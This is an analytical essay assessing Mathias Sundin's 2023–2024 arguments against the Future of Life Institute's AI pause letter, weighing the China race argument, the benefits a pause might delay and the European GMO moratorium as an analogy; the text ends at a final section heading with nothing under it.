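# Mathias Sundin's criticism of the 2023 Future of Life Institute pause letter

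## The pause letter and Sundin's counter-letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. Earlier that month OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter, and by the autumn it had more than 30,000 signatures. The leading companies did not pause. Six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop their work, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" among them.

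Mathias Sundin, a Swedish technology writer and former member of parliament, attacked the proposal in a newsletter, a parody, two newspaper articles, an op-ed and a magazine essay between April 2023 and March 2024. His emphasis shifted from the lead a pause might give China, to what Europe lost by resisting genetically modified crops, and then to Tegmark's predictions of doom. How well these criticisms apply depends on what FLI had asked for, and both critics and supporters have often remembered the request as broader than it was.

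### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) runs about two pages before the signatures. FLI asked "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long computation, before release, in which a developer sets a model's internal numbers by running huge amounts of data through it. It does not include selling or using the finished model. FLI wrote that the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", meaning an official halt. FLI did not define "quickly" or specify a separate length for the moratorium.

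On the first day of press coverage, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter also lacked a definition of a model's power and a method for verifying that a laboratory had stopped. FLI partly addressed the missing definition two days later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. FLI did not specify the threshold, but added that only a very small group of developers could train such models.

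The letter called on AI laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write and adopt shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That sounds like the standard of a criminal court, but in a footnote FLI tied it to a milder phrase in the OECD's AI principles, which rule out "unreasonable safety risk". The letter also called for research to focus on making existing models more accurate, easier to interpret and more robust, and for developers to work with politicians on new regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for machine-made content, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

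Directly after the passage on protocols, FLI wrote the sentence that matters most for judging Sundin's later claims: "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". The signatories wanted "merely a stepping back" from a race towards ever larger models whose abilities nobody could foresee. FLI repeated the point in its FAQ and added that people could go on using products already on sale. The request therefore did not cover narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task such as predicting the shapes of proteins, unless that system was also more powerful than GPT-4. It also did not cover the work of putting GPT-4 itself to use in hospitals or schools.

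FLI based its case for the pause on the claim that AI systems able to compete with people at general tasks could bring "profound risks to society and humanity", and cited a dozen books and papers in a note. It said that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should allow machines to flood the public sphere with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build minds that might come to replace humans, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". FLI held that unelected technology leaders must not settle such matters alone, and that developers should build powerful systems only when there was good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important at some point, and FLI replied, "That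 point is now."

FLI cited the precedents of human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. The FAQ added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar is the precedent closest to what FLI had in mind, because the halt ended and the field prospered. It is also an awkward precedent, because recombinant DNA is the technique behind genetically modified crops, which Sundin would later use as the main example of caution gone wrong.

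### Who Mathias Sundin is

Sundin, born in 1978, was a Liberal Party member of parliament for Östergötland from September 2014 to September 2018, after some months as a substitute in 2012 (Sveriges riksdag, *Mathias Sundin (Lib)*). He sat first on the Committee on the Constitution and then on the Committee on Taxation. He later founded Warp News, a site for optimistic news about science and technology, and the foundation Warp Institute, and he describes himself as an "angry optimist". On 7 December 2023 the Swedish government appointed him to a committee on how the country could strengthen its development and use of AI. The committee, which named itself the AI Commission, had ten members besides its chair, the industrialist Carl-Henric Svanberg. It delivered its report more than half a year early because it thought the political decisions were urgent (AI Commission, 2024). Sundin was therefore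 advising the government on AI policy when he published his last article on the pause, in March 2024. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology who had signed the pause letter, called the appointment "a small sign of governmental dysfunction" in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (Häggström, 2024).

### The first reaction

Several well-known researchers objected to the letter before Sundin did, and Kahn collected their objections on the day the news broke. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea", pointed to the good AI was doing in education, health care and food, and saw no realistic way to carry out a pause without government force. Emily Bender, a linguist whose paper on the dangers of large language models is first in FLI's list of references, was concerned about AI's harms but argued that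 they had always come from the concentration of power in human hands and from damage to the information ecosystem, rather than from AI that was too powerful. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought that mass unemployment and human extinction were not the real dangers, and that the letter would distract from harms already occurring.

Sundin first commented on the letter in the Warp News newsletter in early April 2023. Like Narayanan, he dismissed the questions about lost jobs and lost control as speculation. He added that anyone who does believe in these dangers should agree with Eliezer Yudkowsky that six months is too short. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, thinks that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would by default kill everyone. He had declined to sign the letter because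 he thought its demands were too weak, and wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs.

According to this argument, either the danger is imaginary and nobody needs a pause, or it is real and six months is far too short. That would be a good argument if FLI had offered the six months as the cure, but FLI wanted the time for a particular job. Häggström (2023), in *Are large language models intelligent?*, described the aim as giving lagging safety work a chance to catch up. In its FAQ, FLI said its "central hope" was that companies would stop racing for long enough to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. Similarly, an aviation authority can ground an aircraft for inspection without believing that the aircraft will always be dangerous or that grounding it will repair anything.

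The dilemma also leaves out everyone who is unsure. FLI told readers who doubted that AI would ever match people at almost any task, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. Yudkowsky's position also requires believing that continuing would probably lead to disaster and that no work done in a short pause would change the odds much. Somebody who puts the risk at five per cent can reject both beliefs and still think six months of preparation well worth it. Nate Soares, then executive director of Yudkowsky's own institute, signed the letter. So did Gary Marcus, whom Häggström names as a leading proponent of the view that language models lack common sense, although he and Soares can hardly have agreed on how close the danger was.

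Sundin's inference fails as a claim about what believers in the risk must think, but his complaint that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not derived the length of the pause from the danger is fair. The letter does not explain why the pause should last six months rather than three or eighteen. Within days, FLI conceded that the wider governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped the pause would channel the political will for them. The letter also calls for powerful systems to be built only once there is confidence in their safety, and gives no date for this. If the protocols had been half finished after six months, a strict reading would have required the laboratories to keep waiting, perhaps for years, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than the six-month figure suggests. The words "at least" leave room for a longer pause, but FLI never spelled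 out what should happen after six months.

### A parody for an answer

In the same month Sundin published an open letter, "Pause AI Doomster Pessimism", and named the chatbot WALL-Y as co-author. The title parodies FLI's call to pause giant AI experiments by asking FLI to pause its pessimism instead. Naming a chatbot as co-author is part of the joke, since FLI was suspicious of that kind of product.

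Sundin used the pause letter's form to list things AI could do for people under five headings: climate, medicine, education, poverty and hunger, and public safety. The pause letter, by contrast, describes the benefits of AI in general terms, as "a flourishing future" and a long "AI summer" in which society reaps the rewards. FLI named four dangers but no specific benefits in areas such as medicine, farming or education. A reader who knew nothing else about the subject would come away from the pause letter with a vivid idea of what might go wrong and almost no idea of what there was to gain.

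But the list does not contradict anything in the pause letter. The five benefits would count against a pause only if they depended on training models beyond GPT-4 during those months, and Sundin's list does not show that they do. Tegmark, who supported the pause, also hoped for most of the benefits on the list. In a Swedish radio programme in August 2023, he said that a superintelligence under human control would quickly cure all diseases, lift everyone out of poverty and stabilise the climate, according to the translation Häggström published.

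More surprisingly, Sundin's counter-letter keeps the call for shared safety protocols, the central task FLI had set for the six months. If he meant this seriously, the two sides agreed that developers should have common safety rules and disagreed about whether training should stop while somebody wrote them, a much narrower dispute than the title suggests. FLI wanted the pause first because it thought companies might feel competitive pressure to keep training larger models even if they would like to stop, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Sundin therefore needs to explain why companies would write the protocols together while still competing. There may be a good answer, such as governments requiring the protocols by law, but the counter-letter does not give one.

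Parodies can refute arguments. In the eleventh century, the monk Gaunilo answered Anselm's proof of the existence of God by using the same steps to argue for a perfect island. Nobody accepted that the island existed, so something had to be wrong with the steps. This method works only if the parody's premises are about as believable as the original's. FLI's argument relied on the premise that developers cannot understand, predict or reliably control what they are building. Pessimism may well do harm by frightening voters or putting off investors, but there is no comparable premise about pessimism, so replacing AI with it does not refute FLI's reasoning.

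The parody works better as a criticism of FLI's style. FLI's string of questions beginning "Should we" invites a single answer and gives no estimate of how likely any of the outcomes is. If an equally solemn appeal can carry the opposite mood, solemnity is not evidence. The same applies to Sundin's five promises, which are no better supported for appearing in an open letter. The counter-letter does not address the questions that would decide whether a pause was wise. It makes no argument about China, whether anyone could enforce a halt, or how large the risk is.

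### Sundin's publications on the pause

Sundin addressed the first of those questions almost immediately, in the daily Aftonbladet. *Week 15* (2023), a digest of Swedish opinion pages from the development association FUF, lists two Aftonbladet articles by him, and Häggström complained about both on 16 April. The last piece, Sundin's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024), came out exactly a year after the date printed on FLI's letter.

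- Early April 2023: first reaction to the pause letter, in the Warp News newsletter.
- April 2023: "Pause AI Doomster Pessimism", with WALL-Y, in English, Warp News.
- By 16 April 2023: "Pausing AI is dangerous – then China could take over" and the rejoinder "That an AI apocalypse threatens is pure fantasy" (titles in translation), in Swedish, Aftonbladet.
- Autumn 2023: op-ed on the cost of a pause, with the comparison to genetically modified crops, in Swedish, Expressen.
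- 22 March 2024: *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, in English, Quillette, an Australian online magazine.

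## Aftonbladet, April 2023: would a pause let China take the lead?

Sundin opened the exchange in Aftonbladet, a large Swedish daily, with the article "Pausing AI is dangerous – then China could take over". According to the summary that FUF published on 17 April, he asked readers to think of the breakthroughs that might never happen if a pause damaged the technology. He argued that AI was not a threat and that what mattered was that the right actors used it in the right way. Democratic countries were ahead, he said, and stopping now would let "China, Russia and other malicious actors" catch up or even overtake them. He also scolded "AI alarmists" for presenting "strained theoretical arguments" as the end of humanity. That last phrase is quoted in a blog post by Häggström, Sundin's opponent in the newspaper, so it may not show Sundin's argument at its strongest.

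In his reply, Häggström wrote that humanity was building AI that would surpass human intelligence, that people had to make sure it had the right driving forces, and that this required agreements to slow the pace. He called Sundin's argument about China "exactly the kind of rhetoric" that could feed a dangerous race. He also said Sundin was prejudiced in assuming that companies in China would be slower than those in the United States to act responsibly and work with others. Most of his reply covered the theoretical case for regarding AI as an existential risk.

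Sundin wrote the final reply in the newspaper. According to Häggström, he engaged with none of that theory and called the risks "pure speculation". Häggström does not mention any further defence of the China argument. On 16 April he described the exchange on his blog as the low point of his recent media appearances and likened Sundin to climate deniers and creationists. The post discussed Sundin's lack of qualifications at length but added nothing new about China. Häggström also gave him a reading list, which included Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and a document in which OpenAI warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world".

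### The Swedish debate that spring

Aftonbladet also published the opposite view, by its editorial writer Peter Gustavsson, who supported a pause under the headline "Elon Musk is right, it's time for an AI break". Other opponents of the pause had reasons unrelated to China. *Why We Shouldn’t Pause Research on AI* (2023), a paper in Lund University's research database, argues for stronger governance and for funding transparent research, and treats superintelligence as a theoretical worry that distracts from what AI already does. In IVA's *Open AI research the only way forward*, Sara Mazur, who chaired the Swedish AI research programme WASP, welcomed the debate and was glad that developers were still working on sound technologies.

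In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues examined who was writing opinion pieces of this kind. They searched the debate and opinion sections of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023, found 318 articles that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were mainly about it. Three Swedish-speaking academics divided the articles among themselves and judged whether each one's core argument included a risk. Academics had written 31 of the 74, people in business 15, politicians 14 and NGOs 10, while four had authors from both business and academia. Thirty-two articles included no risk in their core argument, 31 dealt with concrete present risks such as racial bias in face recognition, and 11 dealt with hypothetical or existential risks. No politician or NGO wrote any of those 11. Some columns in the breakdown by author do not add up to their stated totals,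 so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

The study's main finding was that academics led the debate and politicians were fairly quiet, which makes Sundin an unusual participant. His outlook was also unusual, since the coders labelled only two articles "techno-optimism". Häggström's position was a minority one too. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and this was very possibly Häggström, whom the study names as a leading voice. The most common subjects were ethics and regulation, and anyone who read only this exchange would have thought the Swedish debate far more polarised than it was.

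### The China argument in four claims

Sundin's argument needs four claims, some of which he left unstated:

1. Democratic countries lead in AI.
2. China would keep training while they stopped.
3. The pause would last long enough for China to catch up or pass them.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than whatever the pause might prevent.

He was right about the lead. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, found that American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap was probably closer to 14 months in spring 2023, since no Chinese laboratory had released a model close to GPT-4.

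The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had expected people to ask whether others would catch up during a pause. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that six months was too short for anyone to do so. FLI gave no figures, but Epoch AI's can be used instead. If the Americans stop for six months while a Chinese laboratory seven months behind them keeps up its usual pace, the Chinese laboratory ends the pause one month behind. If it starts 14 months behind, it ends eight months behind, and if it starts only four months behind, it ends two months ahead.

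So FLI was probably right about 2023, though by a smaller margin than its confident answer suggests. The calculation also holds only for a pause of exactly six months. The letter asked for "at least" six months and set no end date, and a pause of a year and a half would have outlasted every gap Epoch AI measured. Sundin's objection is therefore much stronger against the open-ended pause the letter allowed than against a six-month one.

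The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position). Published figures usually measure the backward-looking gap, because estimating the forward-looking one requires forecasting chips, talent and growth rates. Sundin's worry concerns the forward-looking gap, which could be longer because followers learn from leaders. In September 2026, Osmonbekov reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts also gave other explanations for their progress. A follower that relied on training on the leader's models would slow down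 once the leader had nothing new to copy.

### The gap in 2026 and the effect of chip controls

More than three years without a pause have not given the United States a secure lead. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The same month Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7 per cent between the scores of the best American and Chinese models. The two figures are compatible, because a small difference in score can take months to make up.

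In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a well-known ranking of text models and cost 40 per cent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented this as a sign that the American lead had collapsed. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers placed the model significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was writing in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might drop as much as nine months behind.

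This is partly because the United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. According to DW, Chinese firms responded by concentrating on open models built on "good enough" technology. Some, including Moonshot, also rented computing power abroad. Moonshot mostly uses overseas providers, and *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) described it as particularly exposed to the latest US restrictions for that reason.

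On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected its development cycles to double. Faisal, summarising the report, wrote that the company usually goes six months between releases. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, might have to delay its next model into 2027. If those forecasts hold, the new restrictions will delay Moonshot by about as long as FLI's pause would have delayed OpenAI.

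This weakens the link Sundin drew between a pause and a Chinese lead. A government that wanted its laboratories to stop for six months could have tightened chip controls at the same time and kept much of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* goes further and argues that safety measures matter so little to the race that even the direction of their effect is uncertain. That conclusion does not directly apply to a complete halt to frontier training, which is a far larger intervention than most safety rules. Chip controls also have not stopped Chinese developers from coming close, and a long pause would have left the Americans relying heavily on those controls.

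### Would China have stopped too?

FLI had asked for a verifiable pause by all laboratories, not only those in democracies. Sundin was therefore arguing against something the letter did not propose, a pause in which the Americans stopped and the Chinese refused or cheated. He was still right to raise that possibility, because FLI had no method for checking that anyone had stopped.

If everybody had kept to a joint pause, China could have caught up but not taken the lead. The letter ruled out training beyond GPT-4, so Chinese laboratories, which were still below that level, could have trained up to it without breaking the pause.

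Häggström complained that Sundin assumed Chinese companies would cooperate less. There has been little evidence since then, and some of it supports Häggström. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the British government's summit in November 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.AI) joined Western developers in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below set thresholds. The United States and China have also agreed that people rather than AI should control nuclear weapons, one of the few existing limits that *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* mentions.

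None of these is a commitment to stop training at a fixed date, and a voluntary promise is easy to break. Kyle Chan, an analyst who testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers wanted AI as a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals, research and public services, and were not aiming for AGI. If so, a halt to frontier AI development might set China back less than Sundin supposed. Chan also told the committee that China's military and security agencies had long sought AI for attack as well as defence, which gives them a reason to resist inspections.

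Some in China also distrust American motives. When Anthropic wrote about pausing in June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed days earlier for a stock-market listing at a valuation approaching a trillion dollars. Chinese executives who see an American proposal as a commercial manoeuvre are unlikely to pause their own work in response.

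Häggström is right that such rhetoric can feed the race. If American executives expect their Chinese rivals to carry on whatever happens, they have a reason to speed up, which gives the Chinese the same reason, and each side's expectation comes true. That is a good reason to ask for evidence before repeating the argument, but the argument could still be right. Chinese laboratories might have carried on during a pause, and the Americans would then have lost ground whatever anyone had said.

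### How bad would a Chinese lead be?

FLI also argues in its FAQ that nobody gains by developing AI that is "super-powerful, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". It hardly matters which country builds such a system if its developers cannot control it, but if they can, Sundin's fear of an authoritarian state having the best AI is serious.

Anyone who gives weight to both possibilities has to compare how likely and how bad each one is. If, for illustration, six months of safety work would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and the pause would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by five points, the pause would be worthwhile unless a Chinese lead were more than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. A verified joint pause would be easier to justify because it would add much less to the chance of a Chinese lead.

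Sundin did not have to weigh the catastrophe against a Chinese lead, because he regarded the catastrophe as a fantasy. If there is no risk of catastrophe, even a small chance of a Chinese lead is enough to reject the pause. The China argument therefore depends much more than it seems to on his dismissal of the risk. Somebody who puts the risk at a few per cent would need estimates that he did not offer.

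### Why no laboratory paused

None of the leading companies paused, so they never tested any of this. Tegmark explained this to The Guardian as a race to the bottom, which matches the competitive pressure FLI had described in its FAQ. The explanation is convenient for both sides, because executives can blame their rivals and FLI need not consider that many executives may simply have thought the danger remote. But the pressure was real, and much of it came from other American companies. Congress could have relieved that part by law, without any agreement with China.

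One of those companies, Anthropic, returned to the subject in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark described how much of AI development AI had taken over. Claude, the company's model, had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. Favaro and Clark thought that systems able to design their own successors could arrive before most institutions were ready, and that people might then lose control of those systems.

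The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) welcomed the post as an echo of the 2023 letter and credited Anthropic with urging companies to consider slowing down or pausing. Anthropic itself was more guarded, saying it wanted the world "to have the option" of a slowdown or temporary halt and expected to join one if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, Häggström pointed out in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which had published similar concerns, called for a pause in development towards superintelligence.

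Under Favaro and Clark's conditions, several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check one another. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and data have many other uses, and anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. Earlier arms treaties had solved comparable problems, but the inspections and trust behind them took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

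Much of this supports Sundin. Anthropic warned that a slowdown which "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe, which is close to his point in Aftonbladet. It added that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. Sundin had seen this problem as a reason to drop the idea of a pause, while Favaro and Clark saw it as a reason to develop ways of verifying a joint one. Anthropic has promised to help develop such methods, but until they exist, its stated willingness to pause does not require it to slow down.

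## Expressen, autumn 2023: what would a pause have cost?

The six-month pause that FLI had asked for would have ended in late September 2023, and Sundin marked the date in his newsletter with a list of what AI had achieved. He then wrote an op-ed for Expressen, a Swedish tabloid, around the time of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and published a longer version in English on Warp News. He argued against regulating AI for now because it had done little actual harm, regulation would hold back progress, and it was unclear what to regulate. He also quoted Tegmark's prediction on Swedish radio that AI would "probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon", though Häggström disputes Sundin's interpretation of it.

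Sundin's third reason was already weak when he wrote. FLI had proposed a limit on the computation in a training run, and on 30 October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. Sundin has a better case against rules for "AI" in general, because the term covers spam filters as well as chatbots. A fixed limit also becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability out of less computation, but six months would hardly have been long enough for that to matter.

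### Which advances needed a model beyond GPT-4?

Sundin listed five kinds of progress that he said a pause would have prevented. As with the benefits in the counter-letter, each counts against the pause only if it depended on a model more powerful than GPT-4. He did not always name the system he meant, so the table gives the best-known examples from the period.

| Advance | System | Date | Would the halt have stopped it? |
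|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million protein structures | AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes | DeepMind released them in July 2022 | No |
| New antibiotics | Small networks trained on laboratory tests, such as the one that found abaucin | Abaucin's discoverers published in May 2023 | No |
| Weather forecasts | DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather | Both teams had posted results by December 2022 | No |
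| New materials | Specialised models such as DeepMind's GNoME | DeepMind published in November 2023 | No |
| Faster office work | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Both were on sale before the letter | No |

The protein structures are the oddest entry, because they were public eight months before FLI wrote its letter. AlphaFold 2 trained for about eleven days on 128 processor cores, and outsiders estimate that GPT-4's training took several thousand times as much computation. The network behind abaucin was even smaller. Researchers trained it on about 7,500 molecules they had tested against a dangerous hospital bacterium, then used it to pick promising candidates from a library of nearly 7,000 others.

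Office work is the only entry that involves general-purpose models. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, published in September 2023, those who used GPT-4 finished tasks suited to it about 25 per cent faster. On a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants who used the model were wrong more often. The pause would not have affected the gain in speed either, because it did not cover the use of existing models.

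A pause would have delayed the next generation of general models, probably including Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. Sundin could have made a better list from what people later did with these models and their successors.

That list would be longer today, although some of the most impressive results of 2026 still come from narrow AI. In September Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with specialised generative models. Rentosertib was already in human trials before the pause letter, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. AFP reported in November, in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, that Google DeepMind's specialised hurricane model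 now forecasts three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead.

A pause in 2023 would, however, probably have delayed one result in protein design. OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with laboratory evidence of binding to all five targets, although specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. FLI can answer Sundin's original list by distinguishing narrow from general AI, but that defence weakens as general models take over work that once needed a specialised system.

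If the yearly benefit of a technology climbs to some level B and stays there, a delay of d years loses roughly d × B in total, whatever the climb looks like. If general models will one day prevent a million deaths a year, a six-month delay would mean half a million more deaths, which is a far more serious objection than anything on Sundin's list. The delay might be shorter than the pause, since developers could keep buying chips and improving their methods in the meantime.

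Half a million people is one in 16,000 of the world's eight billion. On these invented figures, a pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 16,000. Sundin avoids this comparison by dismissing the risk, as he does in the China argument.

### Would the pause have ended?

Sundin has a better argument that does not depend on the list. He thought the pause would in effect have lasted longer than six months. Investors would hesitate to fund a technology that governments or its own makers had stopped as too dangerous, founders would start other kinds of companies, users would stay away, and public fear would harden. If he is right, the letter's careful scope offers little protection, because nervous investors such as pension funds may not distinguish between a language model and a network that looks for antibiotics.

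Warnings alone did not have this effect. In September 2023, six months after the letter, Amazon announced that it would invest up to four billion dollars in Anthropic. But Sundin's claim is about an actual halt, so testing it requires other evidence.

American stem-cell research is a fairly close parallel. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines, much as FLI would have allowed the use of existing models. Furman, Murray and Stern, in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), estimated that the restriction lowered American output in the field to 35 to 40 per cent below its expected level in the first years, but that output recovered while the restriction was still in force, helped by collaboration between leading American universities and foreign laboratories.

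Italy is a smaller example from AI itself. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after making changes. The block did not lead Italians to give up chatbots. But it was short and affected only one product in one country, and the regulator had told OpenAI what to fix. FLI had no comparable list of conditions for resuming training.

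Sundin's claim would need evidence that a halt aimed at the largest general models also reduced investment and recruitment at narrow AI firms, compared with similar firms in places without a halt. The opposite might happen, because engineers with no frontier model to train might work on proteins or the weather instead. Sundin offered no such evidence and relied on history, above all on what happened to genetically modified crops in Europe.

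### What happened to genetically modified crops

Sundin says that an open letter from scientists in January 2000 led the EU to stop approving GMOs. There was such a letter, and it resembles FLI's. The *Open Letter from World Scientists to All Governments* (2000) called on governments to suspend all releases of GM crops for "at least 5 years" and described the techniques as "unreliable, uncontrollable and unpredictable". Its 240 signatories, from 32 countries, included geneticists and plant scientists, but also anthropology students, a podiatrist and a physicist from a Maharishi college.

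The letter came too late to have caused the moratorium. A World Trade Organization panel, ruling on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 (WTO, 2006). The complainants dated it to October 1998, and FoodIngredientsFirst, a trade publication, also puts the halt in 1998. The Institute of Science in Society's *Open Letter from World Scientists to All Governments* (1999), a draft with 126 signatures, repeats a demand that the campaigners had launched in February 1999, four months before the panel's date but after the complainants'.

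Governments had their own reasons for the moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GMOs. Europeans had also just lived through the BSE crisis, in which officials had assured them that British beef was safe. The scientists' letter may have helped prolong the moratorium, but Sundin credits it with far more.

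The halt lasted between five and six years, ending when approvals resumed in May 2004. The panel's finding covers only the period up to August 2003 because the WTO set up the panel that month.

Later events support Sundin much better. The EU reported in the WTO's *EC — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2010) that by December 2010 it had authorised 34 GMOs since the panel began, while the United States complained that approvals had stopped again that August. Most applications were for imports, usually for processing into food and animal feed. Reuters reported at the time of the trade dispute that the EU had approved only a handful of GMOs for growing, mostly in the run-up to the moratorium. Ending the official moratorium made hardly any difference to farming in Europe, where farmers still grow very little GM maize and almost no other GM crops.

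The health fears did not come true either. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. ENSSER, a network of critical scientists, denies that there is a consensus and points out that even a small potential for harm matters when so many people and animals eat the crops. That argument supports further study but does not show that the crops have caused harm. The letter of 2000 was right that weeds and insects would evolve resistance, and the National Academies called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem.

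Scientists did call for a halt to genetically modified crops on poor grounds, and the halt's effects outlasted it. The crops are weaker evidence that a pause creates fear, as Sundin argues, because the European public was afraid before the moratorium began. The same branch of biology also provides the opposite case, a halt that lasted only from July 1974 until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

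At Asilomar, researchers halted particular experiments and had a meeting at which to settle the rules. The European moratorium was a political compromise among governments that disagreed about whether they wanted the product. If governments had imposed FLI's pause, it might have been much more like the European moratorium. The American pause in funding for some gain-of-function research, another of FLI's precedents, began in October 2014 and lasted more than three years.

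### Golden Rice and gene editing in 2026

Golden Rice is the usual example of the harm done by opposition to GMOs. Its developers added genes that let the plant make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In their *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)*, Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its campaign against the rice and estimated that vitamin A deficiency causes one to two million preventable deaths a year. That figure covers all such deaths, not the number the rice would have prevented. The first version, announced in 2000, contained too little beta-carotene, and some of the delay since then has had technical causes.

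The recent delay comes from a court case. According to PhilRice, the public institute that developed the local variety, the Philippine government permitted commercial growing in July 2021, and the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024. *CA stops GMO production* (Bautista) reported that the petitioners included Greenpeace and the farmers' group Masipag, and that the court relied on the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects. No new crop could meet that standard if a court took it literally. PhilRice appealed, and the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2025), with no sign of a ruling since.

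This does look like the permanent fear that Sundin describes, but the same country has approved another GM rice for commercial growing. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops, reports in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that this variety, which has extra iron and zinc, was approved in April 2026.

Europe is also loosening its rules, but very slowly. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) announced a law that divides plants made with newer methods such as gene editing into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once authorities have verified them. Plants with larger changes, and any engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, stay under the old GMO rules. The rules apply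 two years after they enter into force, so 2028 at the earliest, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that there is still no such route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

By then, thirty years will have passed since the approvals stopped. That should make supporters of a six-month pause uncomfortable, even though Sundin is wrong about what caused the moratorium.

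### The millennium bug and the harms so far

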